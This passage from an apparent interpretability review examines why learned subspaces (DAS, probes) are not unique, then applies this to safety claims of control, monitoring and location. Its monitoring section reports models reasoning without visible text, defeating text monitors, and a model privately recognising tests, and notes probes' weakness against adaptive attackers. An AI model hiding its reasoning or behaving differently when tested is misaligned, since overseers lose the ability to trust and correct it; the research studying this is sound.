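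Their conclusion about the toy network is still right. The effective part of the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, points the same way as that of the faithful direction, so both keep 100% after rescaling. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the faithful one. Neither version of the test therefore identifies which direction is faithful.

Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that inputs will naturally move a network's state partly along directions that do not affect later layers. In the toy network, inputs move the state only along (1, 0, 1), and half of that movement is in unit 1, which has no output weight. It would therefore be wrong to require a faithful representation to have no null part.

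Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the toy network can't settle the matter, since rotating its hidden layer exchanges the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They argue that real networks differ because their parts have boundaries. We can add such a boundary to the toy network by treating units 1 and 2 as an MLP and unit 3 as the stream that bypasses it. Here are the effects of swaps within this two-unit MLP, next to those in GPT-2:

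| Swap within the MLP | Toy network | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0% | −8% |
| Mixed or learned direction | 100% | 46.7% |
| Its effective part | 0% | 13.5% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0% |

With the boundary in place, the test distinguishes the two directions. The mixed direction loses its whole effect, while unit 3 is now a component by itself and has no null part to remove. The counterexample works only if all three units belong to one component. The rotation that exchanges the two directions also has to mix unit 3 with the other two units, which in GPT-2 would mean mixing MLP neurons with the residual stream.

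Makelov and colleagues object to explanations that mix attention heads and MLPs because the two seem to do different jobs. Studies of tasks that manipulate names and other text in the prompt have mostly found heads involved, while other studies have found MLPs involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two would be less economical. This is a reasonable working assumption, and they acknowledge that the word "illusory" would be much harder to defend without it. The boundary between heads and MLPs is also part of GPT-2's architecture, so they did not draw it to get the result they wanted.

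### How much does a reduction of 46.7% matter?

The learned MLP direction changes GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, found about the same accuracy, and conclude that DAS failed to find anything relevant in the MLP. They also object to measuring success by log odds, which fall by half even when a swap lowers a name's probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

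That example is far from what happened in GPT-2. Reducing log odds of 3.3 by 46.7% lowers the odds from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a real loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three read most of it, so we shouldn't expect a single component to reverse the answer, although three components with this much effect would.

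The other experiments by Wu and colleagues support this defence. They ran DAS on each head of layer 8 separately and got 0% accuracy every time, including for heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Together, those two heads reached less than 20%. An accuracy of 4.2% therefore doesn't show that a component is uninvolved, since heads that both sides consider part of the mechanism score 0% on their own.

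But the objection does limit what the experiment shows about DAS. GPT-2's MLP contains a direction that works in the way Makelov and colleagues describe. However, a researcher who judged alignments by interchange accuracy, as the developers of DAS do, would never have reported it as the position variable, because accuracy was only 13% even at rank 100.

### Changing one fact at a time

Swaps succeeded much more often in their experiment on factual recall, which used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of facts that the model knew. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome", DAS learned a direction in an MLP meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping along the learned directions very often worked, but replacing all the MLP's neurons had a negligible effect, and so did swapping only the effective part of the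 direction.

In the version published at ICLR 2024, Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two landmarks' states has a cosine of about 0.9 with the null part of the learned direction and about 0.4 with the effective part. Most of the difference between the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower in these neurons therefore has no effect on the MLP's output until a swap along the learned direction turns it into a change in the effective part.

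The weakness is that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the matching algorithm is trivial, because it just returns the source's answer, and that the directions would probably fail on other facts. The objection holds because a single pair hardly constrains the direction. The ICLR version also says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, co-wrote both the ICLR version and the reply.

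Makelov and colleagues tested overfitting on the name task by training DAS on sentences with only two names and one template. The resulting directions worked much better on those sentences than on others. In some layers that do not carry the position signal, they still had a small effect. Too little data therefore makes spurious directions more likely without making them work everywhere.

Neither experiment produced the case that would most worry users of DAS, a direction that depends on its null part and changes most answers on new inputs. The MLP direction in the name task generalises but rarely changes the answer, while the directions for facts often change the answer but were never tested on new facts.

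The experiment on facts does help to explain a puzzle about model editing. A method called ROME replaces one fact in a model with another by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix W. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues prove that every swap along a direction v has a matching edit. If u_b and u_s are the MLP's neurons for the base and the source, the edit changes W to

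W + pqᵀ, where p = (v·(u_s − u_b))Wv and q·u_b = 1

For the base input, this edit adds p to the MLP's output, just as the swap does. The edit stays in the model and affects every position, but the edited model's predictions hardly differed from those under the swap.

Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. Removing the null part of those directions reduced the effect to less than 0.001, on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer. An edit can therefore work through a previously dormant path, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the model.

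### Illusion or latent structure?

Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases of this kind would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues consider a version of this view in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position of the name but have opposite effects. Replacing all the neurons' activations would change both subspaces, so their effects would cancel, while a swap along the learned direction would change only one. The toy network contains such a pair.

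They reject this description partly because strong features that almost exactly cancel seem unlikely to be common. This is a poor argument, because the cancellation doesn't require a coincidence. To first order, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has no effect, any direction with a positive effect must come with others whose effects are negative.

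A much better argument comes from an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the neurons of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the swap caused in the random one. The direction they found reduced the log odds by more than the direction found in the trained MLP. So such a direction can exist in this MLP even if GPT-2 learned nothing about names there. The MLP only has to sit between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it.

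They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because both conditions are nearly always met. The matrix W has full rank, so the neurons can combine to write any signal to the stream. The neurons also retain most of the information that enters the MLP. For a randomly chosen direction of GPT-2's incoming state, a linear regression on the hidden neurons recovered 71% of the variance on average. It would be surprising if every MLP between the two components took part in the task.

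Wu and colleagues agree that these directions will be common, but call them a simple fact about the geometry of representations. This weakens their own suggestion of latent structure, because if a random MLP has the same pair of opposing directions, finding the pair in a trained MLP reveals nothing about what it learned. The lookup-table maps have the same problem, since they exist for almost any network and so can't distinguish one network from another.

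"Latent" is accurate in a more limited sense. GPT-2 would respond if something moved its state along the dormant direction, and a direction is dormant only relative to a set of inputs. Even if the state never varies along that direction in sentences about Mary and John, it may in other texts. We can't determine whether it does from swaps between sentences about Mary and John.

### What it means to use a direction

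Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of the claim that a network uses a direction. For Wu and colleagues, a direction represents a variable if swapping the state along it makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts, for the set of swaps tested. For Makelov and colleagues, a network uses a direction if, without any intervention, ordinary inputs change the state along it and this change is what affects the output. Swaps along the direction in GPT-2's MLP give some control over the answer, but the network does not use that direction in Makelov and colleagues' sense.

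Whether a direction is dormant depends on how much it varies, so the distribution of activations is the right evidence for dormancy. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues rely on this distribution, which can't establish causes. They are right that it can't, but the causal part of the argument rests on the swaps.

There is much better evidence that the network ordinarily uses the direction in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at this position has to pass through the stream, so the signal can't bypass this site as it bypasses the MLP. Among the heads and MLPs, only the heads known to send the position signal write different values along this direction for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues also computed, without using DAS, the direction to which the attention of the name mover heads is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned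 direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

But a cosine of 0.78 puts the two directions 39 degrees apart, and Makelov and colleagues consider both highly faithful. Swapping along the sensitive direction reduces the log odds by 111.5% and changes 45.1% of answers, compared with 140.7% and 74.8% for the learned direction. They also report that DAS finds stable directions in the residual stream, but a stable direction isn't necessarily the only faithful one. Their tests can reject a direction that depends on a dormant path, but several directions can pass. Component boundaries can't narrow the choice either, because the residual stream has no internal boundaries.

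Even the learned direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out. They consider it a matter of interpretation whether an effect that whole-state patching doesn't produce is an illusion or latent structure, but whole-state patching does let us measure its size. In the residual stream, it accounts for 17 of the learned direction's 141 percentage points. In the MLP, where replacing all the neurons gives −8%, GPT-2 does not produce any of the learned direction's 46.7% effect by itself.

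## What would narrow the choice?

Even in GPT-2's residual stream, two directions 39 degrees apart both counted as faithful. Researchers need evidence beyond swaps on the original inputs to choose between such directions. They can vary more of the input, compare a learned subspace with the whole state, check whether a swap produces states the network doesn't normally produce, or make assumptions about how the network represents its variables.

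### Varying more of the input

In the three-unit network that copies its input, the perfect directions form a closed curve because only x ever varies. Suppose we add an input z that feeds into unit 1 and an input q that feeds into unit 2. The state is then (x + z, q, x), and the output is x + 2q. A swap along a unit vector v changes the output by

(2v₂ + v₃)[(v₁ + v₃)Δx + v₁Δz + v₂Δq]

where Δx, Δz and Δq are the differences between source and base. If v carries x and nothing else, this must equal Δx for every pair of inputs.

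When only x varies, every direction on the curve passes. When z varies independently of x, v₁ must be 0. This rules out directions sensitive to variation that doesn't affect the output, leaving only unit 3 and (0, 2, 1)/√5, the direction the output depends on. When q varies as well, v₂ must also be 0. This rules out directions that also transfer a second variable, leaving only unit 3. Varying z or q doesn't narrow the choice if that variable always changes in step with x.

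### Leaving other variables alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a swap transfers one variable without the others. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. To test a subspace for a city's continent, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

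The second requirement excludes the largest family of rival subspaces, those that contain every difference between base and source states. Swapping along any of these has the same effect as patching the whole state, so it transfers Tokyo's language along with its continent. In Llama2-7B, replacing the whole state at the last token of the entity's name scored about 40%, which is worse than the score of about 50% that leaving every attribute unchanged would get.

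DAS did only a little better than that, at 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new prompt templates. Its usual loss rewards only the intended change, and swapping the values in the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss for every attribute that should stay the same. The resulting method, multi-task DAS, scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new templates. Many of the subspaces that ordinary DAS could return therefore also change other attributes, which its own test doesn't measure.

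All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. The model may not represent these attributes separately at this site, in which case no subspace there should pass the test. Results also depended on the layer. For the country of a city, multi-task DAS could change the answer fairly reliably from layer 8, but the Iso score was only 0.5 at that layer and rose to 0.8 by layer 16.

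*MIB* uses pairs of inputs on which two similar hypotheses predict different answers. For example, in a multiple-choice question, the model might represent the right option's position or its letter. Suppose the base input labels its options A to D, while the source input uses other letters and has its right answer in second place. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer "B", while replacing the letter should make it give the source's letter, which isn't among the base's options.

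For Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 77% across layers for the position and 94% for the letter, while whole-state patching averaged 46% and 77%. But in its best layer, whole-state patching reached 100% for the letter, as DAS did. A perfect letter score at such a layer is weak evidence about the subspace, because every subspace that contains the differences would also score 100%. The position is a better test, since whole-state patching reached only 68% in its best layer and DAS reached 91%.

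No method passed on two-digit addition. DAS's best alignment for the carry digit scored 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2, where whole-state patching also scored 35%. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

These tests still count right answers, so they can shrink the solution set but not reduce its dimension. Testing on held-out inputs also can't reveal a distortion that all inputs share. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested rank-one DAS on new prompts from RAVEL, at the last state before the output. In 224 cases, some direction could have a larger effect than replacing the entire input, and the direction DAS found did so in 223 of them.

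### The whole state as a reference

Whole-state patching involves no learning, so its effect shows how much the network itself passes on through a site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare this effect with the total effect, which is the change in log odds when the whole input is the source instead of the base. The two effects are equal at the last state before the output. Patching the whole state at one word in an earlier layer may produce only a small part of the total effect, because the information also travels through other words.

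DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites tested in six small models. The median difference at those sites was 14% of the total effect. DAS also had significantly higher interchange accuracy at 8,800 of these sites, so that measure detected the excess at only some of them.

To interpret such effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps:

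1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and as an addition to patching one other part of the sentence in the same layer. The larger value is the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but the reference is not, don't conclude that the network uses this site.

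They also repeat the swap with attention frozen, so that later layers give each position the same weight as in the base run. If the effect disappears, the swap worked by changing where later layers attend.

Here are four results for a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it"), with effects as multiples of the total effect:

| Site | Learned direction | Reference | Share of learned effect lost with attention frozen |
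|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |

"Cherished" in layer 10 looks like a much better location for sentiment than "sweet" in layer 2 when judged by the learned effects alone, but the reference ranks "sweet" higher. Across all the maps, DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 sites where the reference did not, though the median effect at those sites was only 4% of the total.

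Changing the objective to a squared error removes most of the excess if the target is the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. The effect of patching the learned subspace then stays close to that target across sites (slope 0.91, intercept 0). If the target is the total effect instead, patching the subspace exceeds whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, almost as much as with cross-entropy.

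Bao and colleagues proposed another objective, CDAS, in 2026, which Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested. It trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens, rather than to make one answer as likely as possible. This should narrow the choice more than a target for a single log odds, because each pair of inputs constrains many probabilities. At the last state, its median effects were 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Inside the network, it still had effects at 3,720 sites where the reference had none, because it is trained to match the output of the whole source run rather than the site's own contribution.

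The reference is better at ruling out sites and exaggerated effects than at choosing a direction. In the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes the check even though it works through the dormant unit. The check also counts against the direction that cross-entropy searches repeatedly find, while a large family of other directions matches the reference on average. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that they measure the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the variable's.

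### Natural states

A swap can produce a state that no input would. Suppose that a network's states fill a disc, and a swap combines the horizontal coordinate of the state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of the state at the top. The combined state lies outside the disc, √2 times the radius from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this divergence in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that some swaps leave the region of natural states unless that region is a box aligned with the swapped axes. They also found divergence in practice with Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and swaps along average differences.

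We can't reject a subspace just because it sometimes produces unnatural states. Grant and colleagues call this divergence from natural states harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive, or changes behaviour in ways the test doesn't reveal. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A divergence that changes an intermediate layer but not the output doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it could mislead someone who studies that layer.

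The three-unit network has both kinds. Changing x from 1 to 5 along unit 3 gives the state (1, 0, 5), which is unnatural but harmless, because the output doesn't depend on unit 1. The same change along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which is harmful because it activates the dormant unit 2. Natural states are multiples of (1, 0, 1). The harmful state is 2.45 from the nearest natural state, and the harmless one is 2.83 from its nearest. Choosing the direction that stays closer to natural states can therefore favor the harmful one.

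Grant and colleagues try to reduce the risk by training the alignment to keep patched states close to natural ones. In Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS experiment, this lowered divergence without lowering accuracy. A version that penalises divergence only along the variables' directions improved swaps on new kinds of input in artificial tasks. Neither version isolates the harmful part of the divergence.

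### Planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful swaps work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this knowable by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

max(0, u·s − b)

where s is the input to an MLP in a later layer and u is a direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·s on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes s far enough along u, the unit becomes active and can change the answer. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with the pathways switched off, which showed whether its success depended on them.

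They used four kinds of pathway. The first adds new silent units, the second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the same drive over 64 neurons. All three can push some neuron outside its usual range. The fourth, the in-range pathway, drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions, mostly on two tasks. In the gender task, the model must continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it must choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". When they trained rank-one DAS on the gender task, the pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of successes for the first three kinds of pathway, and in 6% to 25% for in-range pathways. On the agreement task, the share for the first three kinds ranged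 from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen.

These figures show that gradient descent will often use a hidden pathway if one exists. They don't measure how common such pathways are, because Liu and Chen added them and chose their strength. Even directions trained on the unmodified model could activate the pathways when Liu and Chen varied the swap from 0.2 to 4 times its normal size. On the gender task, the first three kinds of pathway then dominated 31% to 77% of successes. A larger-than-natural effect is therefore a risk even if the direction was learned with no shortcut available.

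### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen compare ways of detecting these cases using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every successful intervention a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success that depends on a planted pathway scores higher than a randomly chosen success that doesn't, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank the two kinds of success in the wrong order.

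One detector measures the distance from the patched state to its nearest natural neighbour. On the gender task, its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, so successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate a helpful pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Another distance measure, which accounts for how much the states vary in each direction, did better in some models but not consistently.

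Their own detector examines later layers. For every neuron in the later MLPs, it records the usual range of activity on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with each neuron clamped to that range, and measures how much of the decision margin disappears. A second version first moves each layer's activity towards nearby natural states, which should also catch unusual combinations. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks:

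| Detector | First three kinds of pathway | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works very well when the pathway drives a neuron outside its usual range, but the test's design partly guarantees this. The usual range of a new silent unit is exactly zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen determined the right answer. They treat this case as a sanity check. Pathways that keep the neuron within its range are a harder test. On these, the second version reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. It was close to chance on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

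Clamping also relies on individual neurons being the right axes. In the three-unit network, clamping unit 2 to zero removes the whole effect of (1, 1, 0)/√2 but leaves unit 3's effect intact. Of all the perfect directions, only unit 3 and (1, 0, 1)/√2 keep their full effect. But if we use the rotated axes that Makelov and colleagues describe, the same procedure accepts (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rejects unit 3. The choice of axes is less arbitrary in a language model's MLP layers, which apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately and so have preferred axes, but the residual stream has no preferred axes of this kind.

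Liu and Chen also used the idea to guide the search, by adding a penalty to the DAS loss for unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers. On the gender task with the first three kinds of pathway, the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty therefore steered the search away from a large group of false solutions. They haven't tested it on the other models.

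### Searching after removing the genuine subspace

If a variable lies in one subspace, a search that can't use that subspace should fail. Liu and Chen tested this by restricting DAS to directions at right angles to both the direction learned in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which the states vary most. In models with the first three kinds of planted pathway, this restricted search still changed the answer on the gender task in 8% to 26% of cases, and between 76% and 100% of those successes depended mainly on the pathway. The penalty made success rarer in GPT-2, but at least 92% of the remaining successes on the gender task still came from the pathway.

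The results were very different in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. Liu and Chen counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural decision margin. At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary interventions were suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, they then excluded only the original DAS direction and the direction of greatest variation from the search. The restricted search still succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases on average, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious.

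Pythia therefore has other directions, orthogonal to the first, that can change the answer without any detectable hidden pathway. Liu and Chen take this to mean the genuine signal spans more than a few directions. Clamping gives no reason to reject these alternatives, so it doesn't narrow the choice to one.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement and 10 of its 71 on gender were suspicious. All of them occurred at the last word in layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had been driven outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no planted answer to check them against, and later layers may compensate for clamping in misleading ways.

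Finding no suspicious cases in Pythia is also limited evidence. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. A model could therefore rely heavily on unusual combinations of neurons and still pass this criterion.

These low rates don't necessarily conflict with the 4,300 sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found effects that the network itself does not produce, because the two studies measure different things. Liu and Chen count only swaps that change the answer, and they clamp only MLP neurons at the last position. Most of the effects at the 4,300 sites are too small to change many answers, and freezing attention removes 75% of their sum. The clamping test could entirely miss an effect that works by changing attention.

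### Uniqueness from interventions

Causal representation learning is a branch of statistics that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations between them, from the measurements they produce. Its theorems can narrow the choice to a single solution, but only under assumptions about the variables and the data. Many of these theorems use data from several environments, meaning conditions that change some of the hidden variables.

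The four mental tests show why a second environment helps. In the original group, the verbal and spatial factors imply the same correlations as the general and contrast factors. Suppose that in a second group, verbal ability has twice the variance and nothing else changes. The covariance between the two verbal tests rises from 0.52 to 1.02, while that between the two spatial tests rises only from 0.52 to 0.54. The general and contrast factors can't produce this change if they keep the same loadings and remain uncorrelated. Each factor's squared loading is the same on all four tests, so changing its variance would change both covariances equally.

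Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove a uniqueness result for hidden variables that may influence one another. Their model is

X = BZ, Z = AᵀZ + ν

where X holds the measurements, Z the hidden variables and ν independent noise. The matrix A describes how the hidden variables affect each other, and B how they produce the measurements. B has to have full column rank, which means that no hidden variable's contribution to the measurements is a combination of the others'. An intervention on a hidden variable cuts it off from its causes and its noise.

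Most earlier results required a separate intervention on every hidden variable, so 100 variables needed about 100 environments. Lee and colleagues allow interventions on several variables at once, and the researcher needn't know which ones. For any two variables, there must be one environment with an intervention on the first but not the second, and another with the reverse. Nine environments are enough to meet this condition for 100 variables. The theorem also requires data without interventions, and two noise settings in which the ratio of noise variances differs from variable to variable. Under these conditions, the data determine Z and B up to the order and scale of the variables, along with the causal graph and the intervention targets. Unlike varimax or ICA, this result doesn't require non-Gaussian data.

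### Do language models meet these assumptions?

The assumptions about the variables are a bigger obstacle than the number of environments, since researchers can run a language model on as many inputs as they like. One assumption is that B has full column rank, which means there can't be more hidden variables than measurements. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2 states of 768 numbers. If a tenth of these features are real variables, the assumption fails. Another assumption is that the model relating variables to measurements is linear, but language models may represent some variables along circles or in other non-linear ways.

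It is also hard to create the right interventions. We could intervene directly on a variable if we knew its direction, but then we wouldn't need the theorem. Otherwise, we can change the prompts, but real-world facts limit which variables we can change separately. Prompts about French, Spanish and Italian cities vary the country while the continent stays the same. Varying the continent while the country stays the same is much harder, because few countries have cities on more than one continent, as Russia and Turkey do. Invented facts might break this link, but the model could process them differently from facts it knows.

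Even if the assumptions held, the theorem, like ICA, would identify only how the states vary. Researchers would still need swaps to find out which of the recovered variables affect the answer.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, take an approach closer to DAS, because they want to learn the high-level algorithm itself. They assume that low-level variables, such as neurons, influence each other only through a smaller number of factors. Their "anchor assumption" also requires every factor to have some low-level variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. Under these assumptions, the factors are unique up to simple changes in how they are expressed. The anchor assumption resembles Anderson and Rubin's condition on zero loadings, except that researchers don't have to specify the anchors in advance.

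Saulus and colleagues test the theory on simulated systems and examine the abstractions learned from a network trained on arithmetic. The anchor assumption requires some neurons to serve a single variable. For language models, this brings back the problem that led to DAS, which is that individual neurons often serve several variables. Almost every neuron in a fully connected layer also influences every neuron in the next layer, so researchers could identify anchors only after deciding which weak connections to ignore.

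## Does non-uniqueness undercut safety claims?

No test described so far singles out one subspace in a language model, and the assumptions that would make it unique probably don't hold there. How much this matters for safety depends on the claim. The claim that steering along a direction stops refusals needs only one such direction, so finding another doesn't weaken it. But the claim that a model no longer has some knowledge is false if any subspace still carries that knowledge in a form the model can use.

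Safety claims based on a model's internal states fall into five types:

| Type | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "This intervention stops refusals" | The intervention works on the inputs in question |
| Monitoring | "This readout tracks deception" | Rival readouts agree on the inputs that matter |
| Location | "The model computes the variable here" | The network's own route runs through this subspace |
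| Removal | "The model no longer has this knowledge" | No other subspace carries it |
| Guarantee | "The model follows this algorithm" | The algorithm, its location and its predictions are right for every input |

### Control

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers when a prompt mentions a harmful purpose. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct). Steering against a single internal feature associated with refusal raised it to 93% (120 correct).

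This is good evidence of control, and it would be just as good if a dozen other features had the same effect. But Goel and colleagues also attribute the wrong answers to this one feature, which is a claim about location. The recovered accuracy doesn't establish that claim, because intervening somewhere other than the source of the errors might also restore accuracy. Their better evidence is that the refusal feature interacts with features that detect harm, which lowers the model's attention to the right option. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

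Controlling a model doesn't require a learned direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with the fixed vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained methods.

Interventions that change one behaviour equally well can still have different side effects, just as swapping a city's continent sometimes also changed its time zone. Developers can choose between them by measuring those side effects, without knowing which direction, if any, the network normally uses.

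### Monitoring

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and gives a score, such as the probability that a request is harmful. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

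Their probes often failed on new kinds of prompts, for example on long prompts after training on short ones. Non-uniqueness is one possible reason. A linear probe scores a state h as w·h + b. If the training states never vary along some direction u, a probe with weights w + u and a suitably adjusted b gives each training state the same score as the original probe. The two probes give different scores when a new prompt moves the state along u.

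Probes trained from different random starts varied a lot, especially non-linear ones. Kramár and colleagues took advantage of this by training many probes and keeping those that did best on a validation set. The selected probes also did better on other kinds of test prompts. When they sent only the cases the probe was uncertain about to a language model, the two together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and used the language model less than 10% of the time.

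In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that monitored the text caught 72.7%. They set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

Suppose a second probe had the same error rates. If the two probes made mistakes independently, flagging every passage that either one flags would reduce the miss rate from 6.9% to 0.5% but raise the false alarm rate from 5% to almost 10%. If they made the same mistakes, the second probe would add nothing. A developer who can run two probes may therefore prefer ones that sometimes disagree.

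People can judge whether a request is harmful without looking at the activations, so we can measure how well these probes work, though Alfano and colleagues used language models to produce the labels. But a probe that scores well on a fixed test may still fail against attackers. Alfano and colleagues replayed earlier attacks on Beam and estimated that their probe would reduce the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers can't adapt to the probe in a replay. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

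Readouts of a model's intentions are harder to check, but developers increasingly need them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that sees only text may therefore miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

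Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test without saying so.

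Accurate reconstruction doesn't determine what the words mean. If the first copy always swapped "test" and "game" and the second copy swapped them back, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate. The swaps cancel, like a rotation of the factors in factor analysis. Both copies start out as the original model, which makes the ordinary meanings more likely, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability techniques and with varied prompts.

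The most important inputs for a deception monitor are those on which the model is deceptive. Researchers have few confirmed examples of these, so two readouts could agree on every available test and still disagree on a new deceptive input.

### Location

A monitor can work even if the network doesn't use the information the monitor detects. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study of a language model in which a linear probe can detect the moral framing of a text. The direction that carries the framing is nearly orthogonal to the one that determines the model's moral judgements, and the framing has no measurable effect on those judgements. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from an accurate probe that the framing drives the model's judgements.

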